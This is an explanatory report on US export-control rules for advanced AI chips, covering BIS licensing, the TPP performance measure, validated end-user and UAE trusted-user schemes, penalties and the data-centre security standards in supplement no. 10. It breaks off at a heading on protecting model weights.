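# Security and compliance burdens of trusted-user schemes for advanced computing hardware

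## Export licensing of AI chips and the schemes for trusted users

Under a trusted-user scheme for advanced computing hardware, a government vets an organisation in advance so that exporters can send it restricted AI chips without asking permission for each sale. In return, the organisation must keep its buildings and networks secure to a set standard, check who its own customers are, file regular reports and admit inspectors. The United States has gone furthest with such schemes, mainly because its export law applies to nearly all the chips that matter for AI.

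The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The EAR apply when an item leaves the United States (an export), when it moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), and when it passes to a new user or a new use inside one foreign country (an in-country transfer). Under the "foreign direct product" rule for advanced computing, they also cover a foreign-made chip if the chip, or the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the rule's wording. A reseller in Singapore may therefore need a US licence to sell a chip made in Taiwan to a Malaysian cloud company.

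BIS first placed advanced AI chips under export controls in October 2022 and set out its reasons again two years later in the Federal Register notice *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). BIS wrote that foreign adversaries want the chips to build AI for military planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance, and that advanced models could make cyberweapons or biological weapons easier to develop. It also expected significant benefits from allowing exports of the chips to foreign data centres with good enough security. Trusted-user schemes follow from that expectation, because a flat ban would forgo the benefits and unrestricted sale would ignore the risks.

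Whether a chip needs a licence has depended on its destination and on who owns the buyer. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules usually treat Macau the same way. D:1 covers national-security concerns and D:4 covers missile technology. In October 2023 BIS widened the chip controls to cover all three groups. It also began requiring a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. Exporters had apparently become unsure of this rule by 2026, since BIS issued guidance on 31 May to confirm it (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

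### How the rules measure a chip

The EAR list controlled goods under short codes. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit assemblies that contain them. What brings a chip under 3A090 is chiefly its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that dates from the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is short:

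TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. BIS set the main threshold for data-centre chips at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

The formula multiplies by bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly half its rate on 8-bit numbers, but multiplying each rate by its bit length gives nearly the same TPP. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Manufacturers' data sheets often list a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the regulatory figure excludes that doubling. The regulation's formula also includes a factor of two because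 it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Manufacturers count them as two, so their figures already include the factor.

TPP adds up across chips, so BIS can use the same unit for a purchase or a whole data centre. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let an exporter send a single buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A cap in TPP covers fewer chips as chips improve, so the same allowance would cover only about 850 chips of a model twice as powerful.

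### Licences, exceptions and trusted status

An exporter can lawfully sell a restricted chip to a foreign buyer in three ways, which divide the work between seller and buyer quite differently.

To get an ordinary licence, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to send, how much, to whom and for what use. BIS then refuses the transaction or approves it, often with conditions. One licence can cover several deliveries, but it gives the buyer no lasting status, and once the licensed quantity runs out the exporter must start a new application from the beginning. Depending on the export, BIS may presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. In January 2026 it moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) show how closely a licence can control shipments. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half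 of the volume shipped to US customers, the recipient must run strict know-your-customer checks, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States.

An exporter using a licence exception usually does not have to apply for anything. It decides whether its sale meets the conditions in the EAR and, if so, ships. If it is wrong, it has exported without a required licence. Some exceptions require a little more. Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which the AI Diffusion Rule created for buyers in close partner countries, required a one-time signed certification from the buyer. Notified Advanced Computing required the exporter to file details of the chip and its use at least 25 days before shipping, which brings it close to a licence in practice.

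Under a trusted-user scheme, officials approve the recipient itself. For a data centre, a committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State examines the organisation, its customers and its security plans, and considers whether the host government has given assurances about safe use. After approval, exporters can ship the permitted items to it without individual licences, though they must still obtain a certification from the recipient before the first shipment and keep records. Most of the work falls on the recipient and continues for as long as it holds the status. The status is also narrow, in that a data centre approved under the October 2024 rules could not pass its chips to another organisation, or move them within the country except to another approved site of its own.

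All trusted-user schemes involve the same basic exchange. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described it from the industry's side in *Export License Exception Expanded*: data centres meet strict requirements up front, and exporters can then ship under one general authorisation instead of needing many licences. The checks continue after approval, through reports, inspections and limits on whom the data centre may serve.

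Under a trusted-user scheme, the government gives up its veto over individual sales in exchange for oversight of the facility where the chips are used. The value of this trade depends on where the risk lies. Checking each shipment has some chance of catching smugglers who divert chips on the way to the buyer. But if the chips arrive as promised and the buyer later runs them for a prohibited customer, continuing oversight might detect the misuse, while shipment checks would not.

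A recipient pays a good deal for trusted status before the first chip arrives, and pays something every year after that, whether or not it buys anything. A company that fills a new hall with servers every few months can spread those costs over many chips, and it also avoids many waits for licences. A university that buys one cluster every five years has few chips to spread them over, and may do better with an ordinary licence, even though it is slow.

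### The schemes since 2007

The sequence below matters because several of these rules overlap and one remained in the regulations for 22 months without BIS enforcing it.

- 2007: BIS created the validated end-user (VEU) programme, under which exporters could send listed goods to approved recipients in China and India without individual licences. At the end of 2025 it removed three Chinese facilities from the programme, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) recorded.
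- 2 October 2024: BIS added Data Center VEU, for data centres in countries where advanced chips need a licence, other than D:5 countries. The older programme became "General VEU".
- 15 January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, largely exempted 18 close partners of the United States, and put limits on most other countries. It also split Data Center VEU into Universal VEU, one approval for sites in many countries, and National VEU, an approval for named locations.
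- 16 January 2025: A separate "Due Diligence Rule" created lists of approved chip designers and approved packaging firms, a kind of trusted status further up the supply chain.
- 13 May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.
- 13 March 2026: The Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft had gone to the White House for review only on 26 February, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted.
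- 10 July 2026: BIS took the United Arab Emirates out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and opened licence-free access to advanced chips for a list of approved entities there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) sets the change beside plans for a cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts.
- 19 November 2026: An interim final rule on remote access to chips took effect. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added new licence requirements.

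BIS announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not complete it until November 2026, and the delay caused trouble for companies. The law firm Pillsbury, writing after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, pointed out that the rule remained legally in effect despite the announcement, so companies had to weigh for themselves the risk of ignoring it. Some of its provisions also restated older BIS guidance, and it was unclear whether those parts still applied. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to finish the repeal by the end of the 2026 fiscal year in September, a date it missed by about seven weeks.

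### What is in force in December 2026

BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is now the main rule in the system. It uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. As an interim final rule, it already binds exporters, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

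An exporter now has to ask where a chip is going, who ultimately owns the buyer, and whom the data centre will serve.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the rule restores the earlier destination-based licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips or their use pass to someone unauthorised. The worldwide requirement no longer applies elsewhere. Poland, for example, was not among the 18 partners that the AI Diffusion Rule favoured, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* lists in full. Location no longer triggers a licence requirement for a Polish company buying chips for its own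 data centre in Poland.

The licence requirement for the five added countries does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports. These companies qualify by nationality, without the application and security review that a trusted-user scheme requires. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian start-up needs one even for a much smaller order.

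Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to sell to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located.

The question about whom the data centre serves is new. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country that nobody could lawfully ship to it. The November rule requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre providing such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was meant to bring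 the protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipment.

Little remains of the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule removed the controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and several of the licence exceptions. BIS kept the exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

The UAE's approved-entity list and General VEU are separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announces no change to either in its summary of the November rule. The lists of approved chip designers and packaging firms also remain in effect, with tighter terms for some designers.

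It is unclear whether the original version of Data Center VEU survived the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. That version predates the rule, whereas the Universal and National forms came from it and should have ended with it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, wrote at one point that BIS had removed the Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15 of the EAR, and at others that it had removed only the caps. BIS described the repeal as undoing the changes that the AI Diffusion Rule had made. If taken literally, this would restore the October 2024 wording of section 748.15, with Data Center VEU intact and without caps. This reading seems more likely, but the November rule does amend the part of the EAR that contains the programme, and the newsletter is too inconsistent to establish what the amendment did. An organisation that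 wants to rely on Data Center VEU should first check the current text of the section to confirm that the programme still exists.

The October 2024 programme was open to destinations where advanced chips need a licence, other than D:5 countries. Those destinations now include Malaysia, Brazil and the other three additions. If the programme survives in that form, a locally owned data centre in one of these five countries may be able to earn similar freedom to that which its American competitors have by nationality. If it does not, the data centre's supplier will mostly have to go back to applying for licences.

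## How an organisation gains, keeps and loses trusted status

The October 2024 rules for Data Center VEU show in some detail what the US government wants to know about a foreign data centre before it waives licence requirements, whether or not the programme outlived the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule kept most of the application requirements and added others.

Suppose a cloud company in Qatar wanted several thousand AI chips for a new data centre. Qatar was one of the countries whose data centres could apply in October 2024, along with Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*. Either the company or an exporter hoping to sell to it could apply. The application went to BIS as a request for an "advisory opinion", which companies normally use to ask how the rules apply to them. The request had to give the code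 for each type of item the company wanted and the address of the site that would house the items.

### The application

Every VEU candidate must describe its business and ownership. For data centres, BIS added ten items, which it published in the Federal Register with the October 2024 rule.

The company describes the controlled items it needs and why it needs them. It also has to supply a "technology control plan" that states how much computing power each use requires. Officials can then compare the order with those requirements. If a company asks for 5,000 chips and its plan accounts for 500, they will want to know what the other 4,500 are for.

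It also lists the data centre's current and potential customers, unless a law or a comparably exceptional circumstance prevents this. A data centre that has not opened yet therefore has to tell a foreign government who its sales prospects are.

The company must next describe any business or corporate relationship with organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List (foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods) or its Military End-User List. Only these two lists appear in the regulation, but the explanatory part of BIS's notice also named several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists, so a careful applicant would check them all. The company must also describe its dealings with government and military organisations. In October 2024 BIS did not limit this requirement to particular countries, so a state-owned telecoms company would have had many dealings to describe.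 The AI Diffusion Rule narrowed it to the governments and militaries of Macau and the D:5 countries.

Most of the file covers security. The company describes the physical and digital protection of every site and the rules on which employees may enter or log in. It includes an information security plan, with plans for personnel security and incident handling. It also explains its network design and identifies its service providers.

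The supply-chain item could be very expensive to meet. BIS wrote in the explanatory text that the applicant's plan should keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the regulation itself requires the plan to prevent any equipment of Chinese origin from entering the data-centre environment and to keep Chinese vendors out of the supply chain altogether. Read literally, that covers power supplies and cooling fans as well as routers. BIS seems to have noticed the problem, because three months later the AI Diffusion Rule required only a plan to limit certain Chinese equipment, chiefly advanced chips, advanced networking gear and products that the US telecoms regulator considers a security threat.

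Finally, the company describes its training in export controls and its compliance procedures. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a statement on its letterhead, promising to follow the VEU rules, keep records and let US officials inspect the site. The signature makes it hard for the company to claim later that it did not know the chips came with conditions.

BIS did not expect a rush. It estimated that the rule would produce ten applications.

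### The review and the letter

The file goes to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and which also includes officials from State, Defense and Energy. The committee must vote unanimously to admit a candidate or to add items to an existing approval, so any one department can block either. It can remove a holder by majority vote, even if one department objects, according to the procedures reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

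The committee considers whether the company has used controlled goods only for appropriate purposes and complied with US export controls. A new company has little record on either point. The committee also assesses whether the company can meet the VEU requirements and guard against both diversion and misuse of its computing power. It considers the direction of the company's technology plans and its relationships with US and foreign companies. Officials may visit the site before they vote.

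The committee also considers the state of export controls in the company's country, whether the government there supports the international arrangements on sensitive exports, and whether it has given assurances that the technology will stay safe and secure. BIS listed those assurances among the factors in its evaluation, but in the same passage it told interested companies that their national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments. In practice the Qatari company would need a ministry to negotiate for it. A national champion can probably arrange that, but a start-up with forty employees may find it harder than anything in the security plan.

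A refusal does little formal damage. It triggers no new licence requirement and does not disqualify the company from receiving chips under ordinary licences.

If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter that names the permitted items and any conditions, which it tailors to the risk it sees. According to the October 2024 notice, for example, the company might have to bar people who work for entities or countries of concern, or cap the computing power it sells to them. BIS also adds the company to a public list in the EAR so that exporters can see who has the status. The approval covers any controlled items the data centre needs, except military goods and items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

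Under the EAR, the company's answers count as "continuing representations", so it vouches for them for as long as it holds the status. It must tell BIS promptly about any material change, starting while the application is still under review. The Qatari company would be wise to report a new investor from a D:5 country, the replacement of a network provider described in its application, or a large new customer in a business it had never mentioned. It must also submit regular reports and admit inspectors.

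If BIS later drops the licence requirement for an item in the company's country, the special conditions on that item lapse. The company remains liable for earlier violations, and BIS can still review the records.

### Universal and National VEU

The AI Diffusion Rule rebuilt the October 2024 programme after 15 weeks. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, BIS divided the status in two to reflect an industry in which different firms may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips inside and use them. BIS made the owner of the chips the applicant. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed the same status in its own right. Any other firm whose cooperation the security rules required had to give written assurances, so a company that rented space in someone else's building could not apply on its own assurances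 alone.

Universal VEU was for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or one of the 18 close partners. A single approval let such a company equip data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate" and to adding no requirements beyond the published guidelines when it first granted the status. The company still had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a data centre in a new location and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. BIS could then require a licence or set conditions for entering the country.

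National VEU was open much more widely, to companies based anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. Each approval covered one country, and BIS could add requirements that depended on the location. Unlike a Universal applicant, a National applicant had to list its customers. It also had to explain how it could prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS's example was the "ping time" between a chip and a nearby secure server. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply shows that the chip cannot be far away.

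BIS was not quite consistent about the role of host governments. Under one passage of the rule, as reproduced by AGORA, BIS "may" seek government-to-government assurances before granting National status. Under another, applicants for that status from outside the partner countries are eligible only if the two governments have an arrangement. An applicant would have had to plan for the stricter version.

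Both kinds of holder also had to pass checks on their links with D:5 countries that went well beyond the 2024 questions. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, as the EAR define them, and a joint research agreement counted as a tie. They had to follow the US limits on investment in sensitive Chinese technology even if they were not American. They also had to report stakes held by D:5 entities, except holdings below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed on partner-country stock exchanges.

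The caps worked differently for the two kinds of status. A Universal holder's allowance depended on the total computing power, again measured in TPP, owned by the holder and its parents and subsidiaries. It could place no more than 25 per cent of that total outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. An American holder also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A US company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put 250,000 of them outside the group, but only 70,000 in, say, India, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the whole 25 per cent.

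A National holder had a set ceiling for each country, and that ceiling rose over time. The conversion in the right-hand column uses the H100's TPP of roughly 15,800.

| Period | Cap per company and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
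| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures are totals for installed chips, so a company that had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the following quarter. Chips that failed or that the company sold no longer counted. The last row matches the 320,000 "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) in the White House fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

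These limits were generous compared with those for buyers without trusted status, who in an ordinary country had to share a national allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double this allocation if the country's government gave assurances. Chips for National holders did not count against it. One National holder could therefore eventually own more than six times the computing power that the basic allocation allowed all the country's untrusted buyers combined, not counting purchases small enough to fall under a licence exception.

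The percentages also did not suit smaller companies in partner countries well. A German company with 10,000 H100s could have put only 700 in Brazil under Universal status. The eligibility terms did not bar it from seeking National status for Brazil instead, with a ceiling it would never have reached. But it would then have faced the customer list, the location checks and possibly the government negotiations for just one country.

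### Who has been admitted

The companies known to have held VEU status are mostly manufacturers with plants in China. The list that BIS republished in October 2024 included, all marked "General", Chinese subsidiaries of the chip designer AMD and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, as well as an Intel chip plant in Dalian and a Boeing composites factory in Tianjin. Applied Materials first appeared in October 2007, a few months after the programme began, so by then it had held its status for almost 17 years.

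It is unclear whether BIS ever admitted a data centre. The October 2024 list could not have included one, since BIS created the category that same day. The government did prepare for Universal and National holders. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters dated 29 January, announced codes for both, C76 and C77. BIS could also have approved a company that was missing from the public list, because the AI Diffusion Rule let a newly approved company show exporters its letter before BIS updated the list.

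Applicants had little time to gain admission. The original version lasted 15 weeks, and the large application file would have taken much of that time to prepare, not counting talks between governments. After BIS dropped the successor in May 2025, an applicant would have been seeking approval under a rule due for repeal. Probably no data centres, or almost none, were admitted, although no official statement confirms this.

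The UAE's case offers some indirect support for that guess. Its data centres could apply from the first day, and its largest AI company had strong reasons to do so. But when BIS let Emirati companies receive chips without licences in July 2026, it used a new list written only for the UAE.

### The approved-entity list in the United Arab Emirates

BIS set up the list in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on the list. It can include three kinds of organisation, which BIS treats differently.

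Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have permanent approval. This approval does not cover state-owned corporations, which include many of the country's largest companies, or the agencies' contractors.

The Emirati companies on the list are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group; its cloud subsidiary; and Core42, which builds and runs computing infrastructure. Their status allows them to receive advanced chips but nothing else.

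The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Morgan Lewis called them "hyperscalers", the industry's word for the largest cloud companies, though Apple, OpenAI and xAI do not fit that description. The companies can also use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization for a range of sensitive goods besides chips. BIS gave the example of thermal imaging cameras for guarding data centres.

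An American company that is not among the eight must ask to join, even if its only business in the UAE is one server hall. By contrast, the November rule's exemption for Malaysia and Brazil is open to any company headquartered in the US.

Admission looks faster than under the VEU programme. As in that programme, an organisation asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to pass on the answer. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal vote. BIS published no ten-item application for the list and no security standard. It said it would judge each request for the wider licence exception on national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it gave no criteria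 for requests covering chips alone.

A company will therefore learn little from the rule about what it must build. Morgan Lewis suggested looking at the Emirati companies that had already developed compliance systems to meet US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion under earlier authorisations. Those systems will probably shape what BIS expects of other companies, which favours applicants who know the earlier arrangements or have lawyers who do.

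The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS said they would have to apply to keep their status if they did not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis pointed out that BIS never defined the phrase. It could mean incorporating in the United States, moving headquarters there or passing into American ownership, which are very different demands on a company closely tied to the Emirati state.

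The condition about becoming US companies appears only in BIS's explanation. Under the regulation itself, the approval expires automatically on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", so the two companies could complete whatever conversion BIS has in mind and still lose their status if it did not publish a notice in time. BIS would presumably publish one, but a lender financing a data centre that opens in May 2027 will want firmer assurance.

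BIS said only that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and MGX's suppliers still have to file them.

### How status ends

The G42 and Core42 approvals have a public end date. VEU status has no end date, but BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it, in whole or in part.

The clearest example came on 2 September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese semiconductor subsidiaries and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the list, with effect from 31 December. The companies had 120 days to prepare. Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean memory-chip makers, depend on US equipment and parts to keep their Chinese plants running.

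The two-page document covers the decision in one sentence, in which BIS reports that the review committee "determined to remove" the three companies. BIS gives no reason and mentions no violation. It also skipped the usual notice and public comment, as export control law allows. A separate rule, published alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), had already removed others from the list.

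Ordinary licensing replaced VEU status. BIS estimated that the three removals would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. The actual number may have been lower, because one licence can cover many deliveries, and press reports at the end of December 2025 described licences for Samsung and SK hynix covering all of 2026. With a yearly licence, the plants do not have to apply for each shipment of spare parts, but they must reapply every year, and the US government can change the terms each time.

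An organisation can lose trusted status through decisions that are not about it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, if either government withdrew from the arrangement between the United States and the host country, BIS could revoke the National status of every company there and stop Universal holders from operating in the country. BIS later abandoned the rule, which wasted the work of anyone who had spent the spring of 2025 preparing an application.

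The November 2026 rule carries a similar risk. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with new licence requirements or a downgrade in their export-control status. A data centre with perfect records could therefore have its chip supply restricted because of smuggling by others in the same country.

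### Penalties

A company that loses trusted status returns to ordinary licensing, which is slow but lawful, and the loss itself carries no fine. Violations of the EAR carry heavier consequences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorises the regulations.

For a civil violation, BIS can impose a penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted each year for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI chips, twice the transaction value will nearly always be greater. A company that passed on $50 million worth of servers without permission could owe $100 million. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million each time and up to 20 years in prison for an individual. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in US exports.

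A company with trusted status can break the rules in more ways than an ordinary buyer, because it has made more promises. An ordinary buyer has to respect the limits on its own licences, while a validated end user (VEU) has vouched for its ownership, customers, network and staff controls. Any of those statements can become untrue without anyone noticing.

Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. The Entity List is a more practical threat because it cuts a company off from suppliers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list over concerns that advanced AI chips had reached China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). BIS can also list a company that has trusted status. Under the UAE rule, approval does not override the EAR's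 separate controls on prohibited users and uses.

### Is a revocable status worth paying for?

An organisation pays for most of the secure buildings, new network equipment and legal work at the start, while the savings build up over several years. The chance of losing the status early makes that initial spending less worthwhile.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Let *B* be what the status saves the company each year, after running costs, and *q* the chance that it loses the status in any given year. Over five years, which is about how long a generation of servers stays useful, the expected saving is:

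*B* × [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)³ + (1 − *q*)⁴ + (1 − *q*)⁵]

If *q* is 5 per cent, the bracket comes to about 4.3, so the company can expect about 4.3 years' worth of savings. If *q* is 20 per cent, it can expect about 2.7 years' worth. Before allowing for interest, a company that saves $1 million a year could justify spending up to $4.3 million at the outset in the first case, but only $2.7 million in the second. These percentages are invented, because nobody has a long enough record of data-centre approvals to estimate the real ones.

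The limited evidence on how long trusted status lasts is mixed. Applied Materials kept its General status for most of two decades, while Samsung and SK hynix lost theirs in four months. Since 2024, the data-centre schemes have changed faster than a company could build a data centre. The recent history seems the better guide for someone deciding today, because it concerns the same technology and the same political argument about China.

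There is still a good case for making the status revocable. If BIS could never take an approval back, it would have to be surer of each applicant at the start and would probably admit fewer. The threat of removal also gives a company a reason to keep its guards and auditors after the chips arrive, but only if removal depends on how the company behaves. A company that believes good conduct protects its status will spend money on compliance. If it believes its status depends on relations between two governments, or on who wins the next US election, it has little reason to spend more. When BIS removes three companies without giving a reason, other holders cannot tell whether conduct or politics was the cause. Even if BIS had excellent grounds for the removals, keeping them private weakens the incentive to comply, and publishing a short explanation would take very little effort.

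An organisation that loses trusted status keeps some of the value of its investment. Its building remains secure, which it can show to banks and hospitals that care about security, and BIS may ask for similar protections as conditions of an ordinary licence. Money spent replacing working Chinese network equipment is harder to recover, as is the time a ministry spent negotiating assurances.

How much an organisation would lose by being removed also depends on when it buys its chips. Removal mainly stops future deliveries, so a university that has already received its one cluster loses little. The Qatari cloud company would lose more, because it has to commit to land, power and construction years before the last servers arrive. With 120 days' notice it could speed up a few orders, but not redesign a half-finished building. It could reduce the risk by building in stages, or by signing contracts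 it can cancel if its status ends. Larger companies can also move planned chips to a site in another country, which a company with only one data centre can't do.

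## Security standards for the data centre

Supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, which BIS issued in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, is the fullest public list of what building and running a trusted data centre would require. Its 19 paragraphs range from limits on who may own the company to a ban on windows in the server areas.

The list never bound anyone, because it applied mainly to holders of Universal or National VEU status, of whom there were probably none, and the Commerce Department chose not to enforce the rule, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) recorded. The text remained in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still included it in late August 2026. BIS presumably deleted it in the repeal that November.

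It is still the best guide to what BIS considers secure, so an official writing security conditions into a licence or drafting the next scheme would naturally start from it.

### What supplement no. 10 asked for

As a baseline for information security, paragraph 14 required a data centre to comply with NIST 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security measures, in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". FedRAMP vets cloud services for US government agencies, and High was its strictest level. BIS then added nine measures, or "controls", from the catalogue but gave only their codes. The table explains them in plain words.

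| Code | Subject | What it means in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Role-based access | An employee's permissions depend on the job |
| AT-2(1) | Practical exercises | Training includes simulated attacks, such as fake phishing emails |
| CA-8(3) | Facility penetration testing | Testers try to get past the doors and guards |
| CM-7(4) | Unauthorised software | Computers refuse to run programs on a forbidden list |
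| CM-11(2) | Software installation | Only users with special privileges can install software |
| IR-4(14) | Security operations centre | A dedicated team watches for attacks and responds to them |
| PE-3(3) | Continuous guards | Guards control chosen entrances at all hours |
| PM-3 | Security resources | Investment plans include money for security |
| PS-7 | External personnel | Contractors follow the company's security rules for staff |

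BIS does not seem to have checked these additions closely against the High baseline, which already included PS-7. The baseline also included CM-7(5), which blocks every program except those on an approved list. A company that follows that policy has no use for the added CM-7(4), which allows every program except those on a blacklist, but an assessor working through the codes would still have to record an entry for it.

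BIS also did not specify which revision of the catalogue it meant. *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, a guide from Coalfire, which sells these assessments, took it to be Revision 5. That must be right, because IR-4(14) did not exist in Revision 4.

For the building, BIS cited three passages of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, a Defense Department construction manual for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. It gave section numbers but did not specify an edition. The data centre also needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time. Hardware and software had to detect tampering, and the company had to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". No procedure will do much against a court order or the host country's police, which is one reason the US government also wants assurances from the host government.

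BIS expected the company to base these defences on a written risk analysis covering who might attack, how capable they were, where the site was weak, how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do.

Paragraph 18 set rules for vetting staff, which a worked example below goes through. Paragraph 13, on owners, took its test of foreign control from the US manual for defence contractors that hold classified information, applied it to influence from Macau and the D:5 countries, and added the company's "financial viability" as a factor. A start-up that depends on its next funding round might struggle with that factor even if no one from those countries owned shares in it.

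On supply chains, an applicant had only to describe a plan to limit certain Chinese equipment, but paragraph 3 required a holder to show that it had already eliminated its dependence on such equipment. Paragraph 16 made the data centre responsible for the chips before they arrived. The data centre had to agree a shipment plan with the chip provider, use vetted carriers, keep an unbroken record of who held the chips, and inspect and count them on receipt. Paragraph 17 required a disposal procedure that others could verify, so that scrapped chips could not be used elsewhere.

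### Protecting model weights

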